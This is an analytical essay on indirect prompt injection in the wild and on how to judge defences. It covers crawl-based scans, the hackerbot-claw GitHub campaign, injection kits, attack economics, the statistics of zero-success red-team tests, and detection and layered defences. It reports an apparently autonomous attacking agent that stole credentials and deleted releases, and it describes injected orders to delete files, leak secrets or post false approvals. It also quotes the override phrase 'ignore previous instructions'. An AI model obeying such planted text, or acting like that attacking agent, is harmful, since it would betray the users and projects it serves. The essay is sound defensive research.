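Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The invented example of a service with a million users uses a similar rate, one document in 100,000.

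Site operators had planted 81% of these injections on their own pages, often to stop AI companies from copying the content or to spoil the output of programs that copied it. Most of the injections were not attempts to harm the agent's user. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers.

With two smaller sources added, the total came to 15,387 injections. About 1,500 were meant to get a product or website more favourable treatment. Another 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database, and 13 were requests for the model to reveal secrets or its system prompt. The commands and requests for secrets appeared on at most 151 pages. Even if all 151 came from Common Crawl, they would make up about one in 8 million pages.

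Google published a similar study in April 2026, using several Common Crawl snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of the suspicious text, and finished with a human review. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or text meant to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data or delete the user's files. Google thought these were mostly experiments and pranks by individual site owners, and saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

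The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the actual numbers could be small, such as a rise from 25 pages to 33. At that pace, the category would take about two years to grow tenfold.

The security firm Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten examples that Forcepoint found on live websites. One contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through a PayPal link, and another a command to delete files. Others were less threatening, such as a hidden paragraph requesting that AI summaries credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows".

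Sewani thinks the repeated wording on different sites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but no evidence of coordination. Site owners could be copying a well-known phrase from each other. Sewani does not identify any victim, or any agent that obeyed one of the ten injections.

### From hostile pages to compromises

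A hostile page leads to an injection attempt only when an agent reads it, so a popular page can lead to many attempts. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most popular domains, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites should meet fewer injections than the average suggests. But hostile pages tend to stay online. Of the hostile pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

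The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking them to summarise the pages that contained the injections. Small open models followed the injection in 4.2% of trials, and closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, did so in 0.6%. Models followed injections most often when they received the page as plain text, because this format removed the signs that someone had hidden the instruction from human readers.

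By these figures, a service that read 50 million random pages from the archive each day would encounter roughly 400 with injections, about six of which would contain a harmful command or a request for secrets. If the model obeyed 0.6% of the time, it would follow about one of these harmful instructions a month. The true number could well be lower, because the test only involved summaries, and a model that follows an injected instruction to write nonsense may still refuse to delete files.

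### Text that the scans miss

Common Crawl does not include email, private files or workplace chats. It also skips sites that require a login, which excludes most social media. Google says people have seen injections on social media, and it plans to study them separately.

The share of hostile documents could be very different in these places. An attacker can choose who receives an email, so a person worth attacking could receive far more injections than the average user. Barracuda's analysis of phishing emails shows that attackers do send injections this way, but it doesn't show how often.

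Even on the public web, the scans can miss a lot. Khodayari and colleagues note that a site could show an injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents. Their search could also miss injections in images, in languages other than English, or in unfamiliar wording.

The wording of injections matters most for estimating risk. Both large scans looked for blunt phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would miss the more effective injections that read like routine business messages. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to override the model's task, but this is partly because they searched for overrides. The scans therefore undercount hostile pages, and the injections they find are probably less effective than those they miss.

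### An automated campaign on GitHub

Code repositories offer better evidence of what attackers do because much of the activity is public. GitHub, a website where developers share code, lets projects set up workflows, automated jobs that run when someone proposes a change or reports a problem. In late February and early March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked projects through their workflows.

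*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) identified at least seven target repositories, including ones owned by Microsoft and the software company Datadog. The attacker's account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and claimed to scan for 47 patterns of weakness and test any it found. According to BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418*, the attacker used OpenClaw to find targets. On 1 March, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) warned developers that the campaign was running code on projects' systems and stealing credentials.

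The attacker kept trying after failures. It made six attempts in 18 hours against a popular list of Go programming resources. The first four failed for technical reasons, and the last two succeeded, giving the attacker a credential that could change the repository. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The attacker stole a credential, made Trivy's repository private and deleted years of software releases.

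However, all of these successes came from ordinary flaws in workflows, not from prompt injection. The workflows ran commands that the attacker had hidden in scripts, file names or code branch names. Sharma gives both four and six as the minimum number of repositories where the attacker's code ran.

The attacker tried prompt injection against two organisations. In one project, it replaced an AI code reviewer's instruction file with orders to alter the project's front page and post a false approval. When that failed, it tried again with text that resembled normal review guidelines. The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused both times. The project paid $0.39 to run the second review.

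The other target was Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes two false bug reports with hidden instructions for a Claude-based tool that assigned reports to teams. One told the tool to label every open report and the other told it to edit a file that controls who reviews code, but both attempts failed. The attacker had apparently read the tool's defensive instructions, because one injection told the tool to ignore specific warnings in them.

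The campaign included four known prompt injections, none of which led to a compromise. Four attempts are too few to show that the reviewers were safe, but the campaign is evidence that automated attackers already try prompt injection alongside other methods. They also have many potential targets, since Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows that used the same Claude tool.

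### Injection kits for sale

Criminals can now buy tools that write injections. *Notes from Underground*, by the security firm Proofpoint, describes tools advertised on closed forums in 2026, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Calendar invitations may be especially useful to an attacker, because some calendars add them automatically and an assistant may read them before the user accepts.

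In *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, Tarre (2026) notes that agents may not follow these instructions reliably. One PDF contained an instruction to send spreadsheets to the attacker, but an agent might not read that part of the file as text. An advertisement for such a tool is evidence that the seller expects to find buyers, but not that the tool works. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the tools to wider attention in August, but it relayed Proofpoint's research and reported no new cases.

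Proofpoint suspects most criminals have little reason to switch to prompt injection while tricking people still works so well. Whether they switch depends on how much each method costs and earns.

### Cost per success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. If each attempt costs c, then

expected cost per success = c/p

An attack makes money on average if this cost is lower than V, the value of a success to the attacker. It breaks even at a success rate of c/V.

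Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker sends mass emails for $0.001 each, and one in 100 reaches an agent with access to something worth stealing. Each attempt on such an agent then costs $0.10, and a typical success earns $20. A second attacker writes to finance staff at large companies. Each of these attempts costs $50 because it requires research, and a success earns $200,000.

| | Mass attack | Targeted attack |
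|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.10 | $50 |
| Value of a success | $20 | $200,000 |
| Cost per success at a 1% success rate | $10 | $5,000 |
| Cost per success at a 0.1% success rate | $100 | $50,000 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 0.5% | 0.025% |

When the success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the mass attacker goes from earning $10 per success to losing $80. The targeted attacker still earns $150,000 per success on average, but each success now takes about 1,000 messages. Someone would probably notice if one person received that many, so the attacker would have to spread them over many companies or do most of the testing in private.

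A lower success rate can therefore reduce compromises by more than the formula for accumulated risk suggests, because mass attackers who are losing money may give up. The people still at risk are mainly those worth attacking individually.

The cost per attempt can also fall. In the example, it is $0.10 because only one email in 100 reaches a suitable agent. If agents become common enough that one email in ten reaches one, each attempt will cost $0.01. A success at the 0.1% rate will then cost $10 again, so the growth in the use of agents will have cancelled out a tenfold improvement in the defence.

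Some attackers don't need to make a profit. Hackerbot-claw asked for cryptocurrency donations, but it also vandalised a project's front page for no obvious gain.

### Why mass harm has not appeared

Yaniv Miron, a researcher at Proofpoint, said in July 2026 that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation rather than observed attacks. This is a serious objection to the argument that small success rates add up, because if compromise is almost certain, there should be many victims by now. However, a high risk across a whole population is compatible with only a few scattered victims a year.

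Something similar is true of internet crime in general. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the security researchers Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users seem to go unharmed each year when so many have weak defences. They argue that an attacker who goes after everyone has to make a profit on average, so it is wrong to think about mass attacks by assuming, as security experts often do, that a user is only as safe as their weakest defence. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts were worth. Many people therefore remain safe even though an attack on them would work.

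Suppose that a prompt injection works 20% of the time on the assistants of 1% of users, and never on anyone else's. An attacker who can't tell which assistants are vulnerable will succeed in 0.2% of attempts on average. At $0.10 per attempt, each success costs $50. If a success earns only $20, the large share of immune assistants makes the attack unprofitable, which keeps the vulnerable ones safe too.

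This protection disappears if the attacker can cheaply find the weak assistants. If checking each user costs one cent, finding a weak assistant costs $1 on average, and each success then costs $5.50. Hackerbot-claw could check projects this way on GitHub because they publish their workflow files, but private mailboxes are harder to examine from outside.

Prompt injection also differs from the dog's-name attack because many users share a model. If one text works on many victims, the attacker doesn't have to learn something new about each of them. If finding that text costs F and the attacker uses it in N attempts, the cost per success becomes (c + F/N)/p.

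Suppose a search costs $10,000 and finds a text that works half the time. Over 100,000 attempts at $0.10 each, each success costs $0.40. If the provider blocks the text after 1,000 attempts, that rises to $20.20, slightly more than the $20 that a success earns. A fast response can therefore discourage mass attacks even when the model is vulnerable.

People who expect more harm also note that users may not notice some compromises. Most of the successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition had to go unnoticed by the user. One of the calendar invitations that Proofpoint found contained instructions for the agent to upload data and then delete the instructions. Investigators could reconstruct the hackerbot-claw campaign from public records, which don't exist for a private mailbox. Concealment could plausibly explain a lack of reports about stolen documents, but it is a less convincing explanation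 for a lack of reports about large financial losses, because people tend to notice when their money is gone.

Another reason could be that agents have only recently become worth attacking. Google says that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even after an injection had compromised them, and that more capable systems are now more valuable targets. If so, the low level of harm up to 2025 is weak evidence about the level of harm in 2027. This explanation would be less persuasive if agents gained access to many more payment accounts and company systems but attacks did not rise.

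Automation could also make prompt injection easier. Hamsen and colleagues think that agents like hackerbot-claw make it easier to experiment with attacks, and the kits that Proofpoint describes reduce the skill required. However, researchers at the security firm Sophos found that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their toolkits, although more had been trying to hire AI specialists since January 2026. Automation also makes other attacks easier. Hackerbot-claw succeeded with ordinary software flaws and failed with prompt injection, so an attacker would have had good reason to concentrate on the flaws.

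But attackers can sometimes combine methods. Someone who is already sending phishing emails can add a hidden injection for almost nothing, as the attackers in Barracuda's analysis did. The break-even success rate is c/V, and c is close to zero in this case, so the injection can be worth including even if it rarely works.

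## How small a success rate testing can establish

To judge whether a defence is good enough, a provider has to compare the attack success rate with a target, such as the 5.5 in 100 million that the invented service with a million users needed. A few hundred attempts are enough to measure a rate of 5%. Very low rates are much harder to measure, because most tests of a good defence end without a successful attack, which is compatible with many rates above zero.

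### No successes in n attempts

If the true success rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, a clean test rules out a rate at 95% confidence if that rate would give such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

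highest compatible rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it to estimate the highest plausible rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels, and at 99% the 3 becomes 4.6.

The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test, so the rule alone does not mean that this probability is 95%.

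To rule out a success rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs as many failed attempts in a row as an attacker would need for a 95% chance of success at that rate. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million attempts, or about 4.7 million if one of them succeeds. Ruling out rates above 5.5 in 100 million takes about 54 million attempts without a success. The invented service meets 182,500 hostile documents a year, so it would need about 300 years without a compromise to reach that number.

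### Zero out of 129

In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks like these could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. The Decoder reported the result under a headline suggesting that the model may have solved prompt injection.

Each scenario had ten attempts, 1,290 in all. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt would be 0.23%. But attempts in the same scenario share a task and a web page, and without safeguards the roughly 48 successful attempts against Opus 5 came from only 11 scenarios. Ten more attempts in the same scenario therefore provide much less evidence than ten new scenarios, and the right limit is somewhere between 0.23% and 2.3%, which is the limit if each scenario counts as a single attempt.

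The result is also better evidence about auto mode than about Opus 5. Against another model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's testers succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. For Claude Opus 4.8, auto mode cut the number from 81 to one.

Combining results for the separate layers gives a lower figure than the direct test, but may not justify a stronger claim because the results come from different models. Auto mode stopped the attacks in all 71 scenarios where Mythos 5 alone had failed, so by the rule of three it should miss no more than about 4% of such cases. Opus 5 alone failed in 8.5% of scenarios. Multiplying the two rates gives about 0.35%, far below the 2.3% from the direct test.

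The multiplication is valid only if attacks that fool Opus 5 are no better than others at getting past auto mode. An injection that reads like a routine business request could plausibly do both. Anthropic describes the two parts of auto mode, one for incoming text and one for the agent's actions, as failing independently. A test in which no attack succeeds cannot confirm that, because it contains no defense failures to compare.

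### Six thousand emails

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw agent an email address, posted it on the technology forum Hacker News, and challenged people to make the agent reveal a file of secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. People posed as administrators and auditors, wrote in several languages, and sent fake incident reports. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports a later total of 6,000 attempts, still with no leak.

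For 6,000 independent attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, on the success rate. That limit applies to further emails of the same kind, sent to the same agent in the same unusual circumstances.

After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping emails that resembled earlier ones, so some of the 6,000 hardly tested it. Around the 500th, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An agent that receives one hostile email among thousands of ordinary ones has no such warning. The emails were also not independent, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Counting each of the 2,000 people as a single trial would raise the upper limit on the success rate to 0.15%.

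Most of the attacks were also single messages. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. The same model did far worse in Anthropic's computer-use tests, where it faced a stronger attacker.

The email test is still good evidence that casual attackers now find a capable model hard to fool. Willison, who had called an 11.2% success rate catastrophic the year before, took the result as a sign that developers' training was working. But he advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

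### Attacks that nobody sampled

Irarrázaval's test cost about $500, or roughly eight cents an email. At that price, 3 million attempts would cost $250,000, which a large developer could easily afford. It would be much harder to find 3 million independent attacks that resemble what real attackers will send.

Suppose that one text in a million takes over an assistant every time and the rest never work. A test of 6,000 randomly chosen texts has a 99.4% chance of finding nothing, in which case the rule of three correctly puts the average success rate below 0.05%. But an attacker who finds the one effective text will succeed on every attempt. The rule of three applies to future attempts drawn from the same source as the tested ones, while an adaptive attacker looks for a source of texts that succeed more often.

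In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Argon in 100 scenarios and broke none, which puts an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate for that attacker and budget. But when Argon attacked itself with more queries, it broke 34 of the same 100 scenarios.

Fixed test sets also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic retired one public benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, after several generations of Claude scored at or near the maximum, and it warns that a model can do well on known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke likewise had reported attack success rates near zero beforehand.

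Tests can also overstate the danger. As Anthropic points out, real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

### What counts as a success

A success rate also depends on how the tester scores the results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One kind translated the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% of the time when a second model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. In many cases the target model had only translated the request back into English.

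The number of responses allowed per request could change which attack method ranked higher. On one model, a method that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded for 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each, while a fictional-story template succeeded for 32% with one response each. When both methods were allowed up to five responses per request, the template succeeded for 66% and the rewriting method for 16%. The rewriting method was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

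Their most relevant result for a test that finds no successes came from asking Llama 2, an older Meta model, the 50 requests without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of the three scoring methods found a harmful answer. The rule of three still allows a rate of up to 6% after that result. With 100 responses per request, the judging model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal manual review put the share at 42%. A per-attempt rate too small to show up in 50 trials became a large rate over 100 attempts. The experiment used plain requests and one small, old model, so its percentages can't be used to estimate rates for current agents, but a test of prompt injection could miss a small rate in the same way.

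Scoring errors matter more as rates fall. If the true rate is one in a million and an automatic grader wrongly reports a success once in 10,000 failed attempts, three million attempts would produce about three real successes and 300 false ones. A person could check those 303 cases. Missed successes are harder to correct, because nobody will read millions of apparent failures. If the grader misses half of all successes, the upper limit on the success rate after a test with no reported successes doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

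Developers are also hard to compare because their testing methods differ. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks in one setting. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

Figures from the same developer may not be comparable. Anthropic measured 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 using an automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment, and zero for Opus 5 using professional testers' attacks with ten attempts in each scenario. The drop from 1.4% to zero therefore does not measure improvement.

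### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no successful attacks would be more informative if it also measured how close each attempt came to succeeding. Jones and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea. They estimate the probability that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many responses or by directly calculating the probability of a particular answer. Of two queries that both produced safe answers, one may have a one in 100 chance of producing an unsafe answer and the other a one in 10 million chance.

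Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that the highest values in larger and larger samples often follow a regular pattern. If p is the risk of the worst query expected among n queries, the method assumes that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues then fit this pattern to only the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to larger n.

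In the invented example below, −ln p is 16 for 100 queries and 12 for 1,000. Each later value is also three-quarters of the previous one.

| Number of queries | Risk of the worst query to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 160,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 8,100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 850 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 160 | Forecast |

Sampling one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing here. Measuring probabilities for the same queries shows that much riskier ones will turn up in a large deployment.

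Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using Claude models from 2024. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, including some with only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one bad response among all the queries, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

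A twentyfold error may be tolerable when the alternative is a test with no successful attacks, which rules out only rates above 0.3%. A bigger problem for prompt injection is that the method assumes the same mixture of queries in testing and in use. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and note that real attackers may. An attacker who searches for effective texts can find one that is far more likely to succeed than a forecast from random texts would predict.

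Measuring the probabilities would also take more work for agents, because a compromise may take several tool calls and a tester would often have to run the whole task many times for each injection. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live traffic as well, where the forecast could be updated as what people send changes. A provider could use the probabilities to notice attacks getting closer to success before any of them worked.

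### Rates too low to demonstrate

Engineers faced a similar problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate the failure rates such systems require: *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. A common target for the most critical aircraft functions is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

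Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that before testing, every success rate between 0 and 100% seems equally likely. After n attempts without a success, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the next m attempts also fail = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is about 50%, so a clean record gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length. Being 99% confident that the next year will be clean would take about 99 clean years. Someone with good reason to expect a low rate from the start can be more confident, but the extra confidence has to come from something other than the test.

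Butler and Finelli examined a possible workaround in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two moderately reliable ones will almost never fail together. But confirming this independence at such low failure rates requires as much testing as the original problem did. The estimate of 0.35% for Opus 5 with auto mode depends on the same kind of independence assumption.

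AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers, because they can run millions of attempts in parallel within days. But they also have to defend against attackers who search for injections that work, whereas the weather an autopilot faces doesn't depend on its weaknesses.

### Unproven safety and proven danger

A test in which no attack succeeds can fail to show that the success rate is negligible, but it gives no evidence that the rate is large. Using the 2.3% upper limit for Opus 5 as an estimate would predict about 4,200 compromises a year from the invented service's 182,500 hostile documents, but the test result is equally compatible with none.

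*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can give bad results when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions, and recommends using the full range of plausible rates and all the available information. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several 95% limits gives a result more pessimistic than 95%. For example, a forecast that used both the highest plausible number of hostile documents and the highest plausible success rate would describe a very unlikely year.

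The argument that small rates add up can justify refusing an agent access to irreplaceable records, because nobody has shown that the rate is negligible. Using the same argument to predict that a compromise is nearly certain requires evidence that the rate is high enough, given the number of attempts, for the expected number of successful attacks to reach about three.

A single success can be enough to establish a minimum rate. Against Opus 4.8 with auto mode, one of the 1,290 browser attempts worked. If the attempts were independent, the success rate was at least 0.004% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the invented service would have at least seven compromises a year if its attackers were as good as Anthropic's testers. No browser attempt on Opus 5 succeeded, so that result can't establish a minimum above zero. In coding, 0.18% of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 succeeded even with the probes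 on. The prediction for coding is therefore based on measured successes, and the main doubt is how many real attackers are as capable as Shade.

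## Whether one success is enough

People in computer security often say that an attacker has to be lucky only once, while the defender has to be lucky every time. This assumes that a single compromise gives the attacker what they want and that earlier failures do them little harm. The argument that small success rates add up relies on the same two assumptions, but a success rate measures only the chance of a compromise.

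### From Brighton to computer security

On 12 October 1984 the Provisional IRA set off a bomb in the Brighton hotel where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The bomb killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. In a statement later that day, reprinted by TheJournal.ie, the IRA warned, "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always".

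The threat was that the IRA could keep trying, and one success would kill the prime minister. The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated `Real IRA' needs to `get lucky' only once* applied the same reasoning to a later group, the Real IRA, which seemed to be keeping up its attacks so that one would eventually succeed.

Security writers have often made a slightly different point. Schneier (1997), in *Cryptography, Security and the Future*, wrote that defenders have to protect against every possible vulnerability, while an attacker needs only one flaw to compromise the whole system. His point concerns the number of flaws at any one time, so it could hold even for an attacker who tries only once. He did not conclude that defence was hopeless, and in a closely related essay, *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, he added that nobody can guarantee complete security and that commerce already operates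 despite some fraud.

The IRA's version holds only if failed attempts do the attacker little harm. The Brighton attempt failed, and the man who planted the bomb went to prison in 1986 after police found part of his palm print on the hotel's registration card. Schneier's version holds only if one flaw is enough to open the whole system. That is true of an agent that can email a confidential file to a stranger, but hijacking an agent that can only label bug reports may give the attacker no more than a foothold.

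### A million bugs

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates the problem of many openings with a numerical example. A large program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the IRA, wants to break into a British Army computer and can test the program for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to keep him out, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

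Anderson writes that after a year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000. Brian's bugs are a tenth of the total, so there is only a 10% chance that they include Paddy's.

The printed figures contain an error that overstates Brian's chances. Ten million hours of testing would find about 10,000 of the million bugs, not 100,000, so the chance that he has found the bug Paddy found is about 1%. He would need roughly 100 million hours to reach 10%.

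Brian does badly because there are so many bugs, all equally hard to find, that the two searches hardly overlap. If the program had only 1,000 bugs and each took a tester a million hours on average to find, Paddy would still find about one a year, but Brian would find more than 99.99% of them in his first year, almost certainly including Paddy's.

Anderson considers three things that could help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than the defence requires. A single fix might remove a large class of bugs, as a new compiler could for one common programming error. Or designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely, though he doubts that software companies would accept the inconvenience.

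Prompt injection resembles the program with a million bugs in that an attacker could write a practically unlimited number of texts. But many of those texts exploit the same weakness, and training can work like Anderson's compiler. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against injections disguised as the model's own reasoning, it weakened a whole family of attacks at once. Automated searches also tend to converge on a few tricks, so a developer's search may overlap with an attacker's far more than Brian's does with Paddy's. A developer could measure the overlap by checking how many of the attacks reported by outsiders it had already collected.

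### The intruder's dilemma

The security practitioner Richard Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, reversed the usual rule. An intruder inside an organisation leaves traces, and the defender has to notice only one to begin a response. An intruder who enters more systems leaves more traces, so larger break-ins are easier to discover.

Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* disputes the idea that defenders must be perfect. It argues that monitoring forces attackers to be perfect, because one mistake can reveal them. On this view, defenders are winning if an undetected attack costs more than the assets are worth, even when the system has flaws. Securosis, a security research firm, accepts that an attacker needs only one success to get in, but argues that the advantage shifts once defenders also aim to detect and contain intruders.

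Small chances of detection add up when an attack takes several steps. If each step has a 20% chance of alerting the defender, independently of the others, a five-step attack goes unnoticed 33% of the time and a ten-step attack 11% of the time.

Some prompt injections have too few steps for this to help. In OpenAI's test of the Atlas browser agent, the agent read one email and sent one resignation letter. Even when an attack needs several actions, an agent can finish them within seconds, using an account that is supposed to have access. An alarm an hour later may protect other users, but it won't bring back a letter or a confidential file that has already been sent. Bejtlich also notes that detection depends on how much the defender can see, which the security team often doesn't control.

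### Detection as a limit on retries

Detection can still stop an attack that takes one step if the attacker is likely to fail many times first. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the provider detects a failed one. Assume that the provider cuts the attacker off as soon as it detects an attempt. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
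- It fails and the provider detects it, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker tries again.

An unnoticed failure only postpones the result. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is therefore the probability of the first outcome divided by the combined probability of the first two:

chance of ever succeeding = p / (p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected is at most about 2%, however many attempts they plan. The table shows this chance for several detection rates, with the success rate per attempt fixed at 0.1%.

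| Attempts planned | No detection | 0.1% detection | 1% detection | 5% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | 9.1% | 2.0% |

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the attacker gets about 20 attempts on average before succeeding or losing access. Even a 1% chance of detection per attempt keeps the attacker's cumulative chance of success from approaching 100%.

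When d is much larger than p, the attacker's overall chance of success is close to p/d, so halving the success rate per attempt roughly halves that chance. Without detection, halving the rate only means that a patient attacker has to send twice as many messages. Making a model more resistant therefore helps more in a service that also watches for failed attempts.

The formula uses the detection rate for failed attempts because an alarm set off by a successful one may come too late. Detection also has to lead to action against the attacker. A filter that deletes a hostile email and does nothing else lowers p but leaves d at zero, because the sender can write another. A model that ignores an injection and finishes its task without reporting it has the same effect. Hackerbot-claw, the automated attacker on GitHub, failed four times in public against one project and succeeded on the fifth.

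### When the limit fails

An attacker who rehearses in private, as GPT-Red did in a simulation before attacking OpenAI's vending machine agent, hides the early failures from the provider. If the rehearsed message has a 50% chance of success and the detection rate is 5%, the attacker still has a 95% chance of eventually succeeding. This problem is older than language models. Bejtlich (2009) argued in *The Problem with Automated Defenses* that automated defences are the easiest to get past because an intruder can keep testing attacks against them, possibly undetected, until one is sure to work.

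Disposable accounts also defeat the limit. If the provider can block only the account that sent a message, the 2% applies to each account. An attacker with 35 accounts has a 50% chance of success and sends about 690 messages in total, almost exactly the number needed for the same chance without detection. The only effect of detection is that the attacker needs 35 accounts. The same calculation applies to 35 separate attackers with one account each, so limiting each attacker's chance of success doesn't limit the overall risk to a large service with many attackers.

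The model also depends on attempts arriving one at a time and the provider reacting immediately. If an attacker sends 1,000 emails overnight and nobody checks the alarms until morning, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, the same as with no detection.

Sometimes a provider cannot block the attacker because it does not know who they are. If it finds an injection on a web page or in a public comment, it can keep its agents away from that text but may not learn who wrote it. If an agent read 40 documents before doing something strange, investigators may not even know which one caused it.

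The limit is most realistic where an attacker can't easily replace an identity or practise elsewhere. For example, a company could require suppliers to register before its purchasing agent reads their messages. A supplier caught sending an injection would lose both its account and its contract.

### Layers that fail together

Providers often combine defences, such as a detector that screens incoming text and a model trained to resist whatever gets past it. If each defence misses 1% of attacks and the failures are independent, only 0.01% of attacks, or one in 10,000, get past both.

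The result is much worse if some attacks defeat both layers for the same reason. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures are shared. Then 0.1% of all attacks get through both layers because of the shared weakness. The other failures, 0.9% for each layer, coincide by chance in about 0.008% of attacks. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent layers.

Adding a third layer with the same shared weakness hardly helps. Three independent layers would together miss one attack in a million, but if the same 0.1% of attacks defeat all three, the combined miss rate stays just above 0.1%. A different kind of layer that stops half of those attacks would help more, even if it missed half of everything else.

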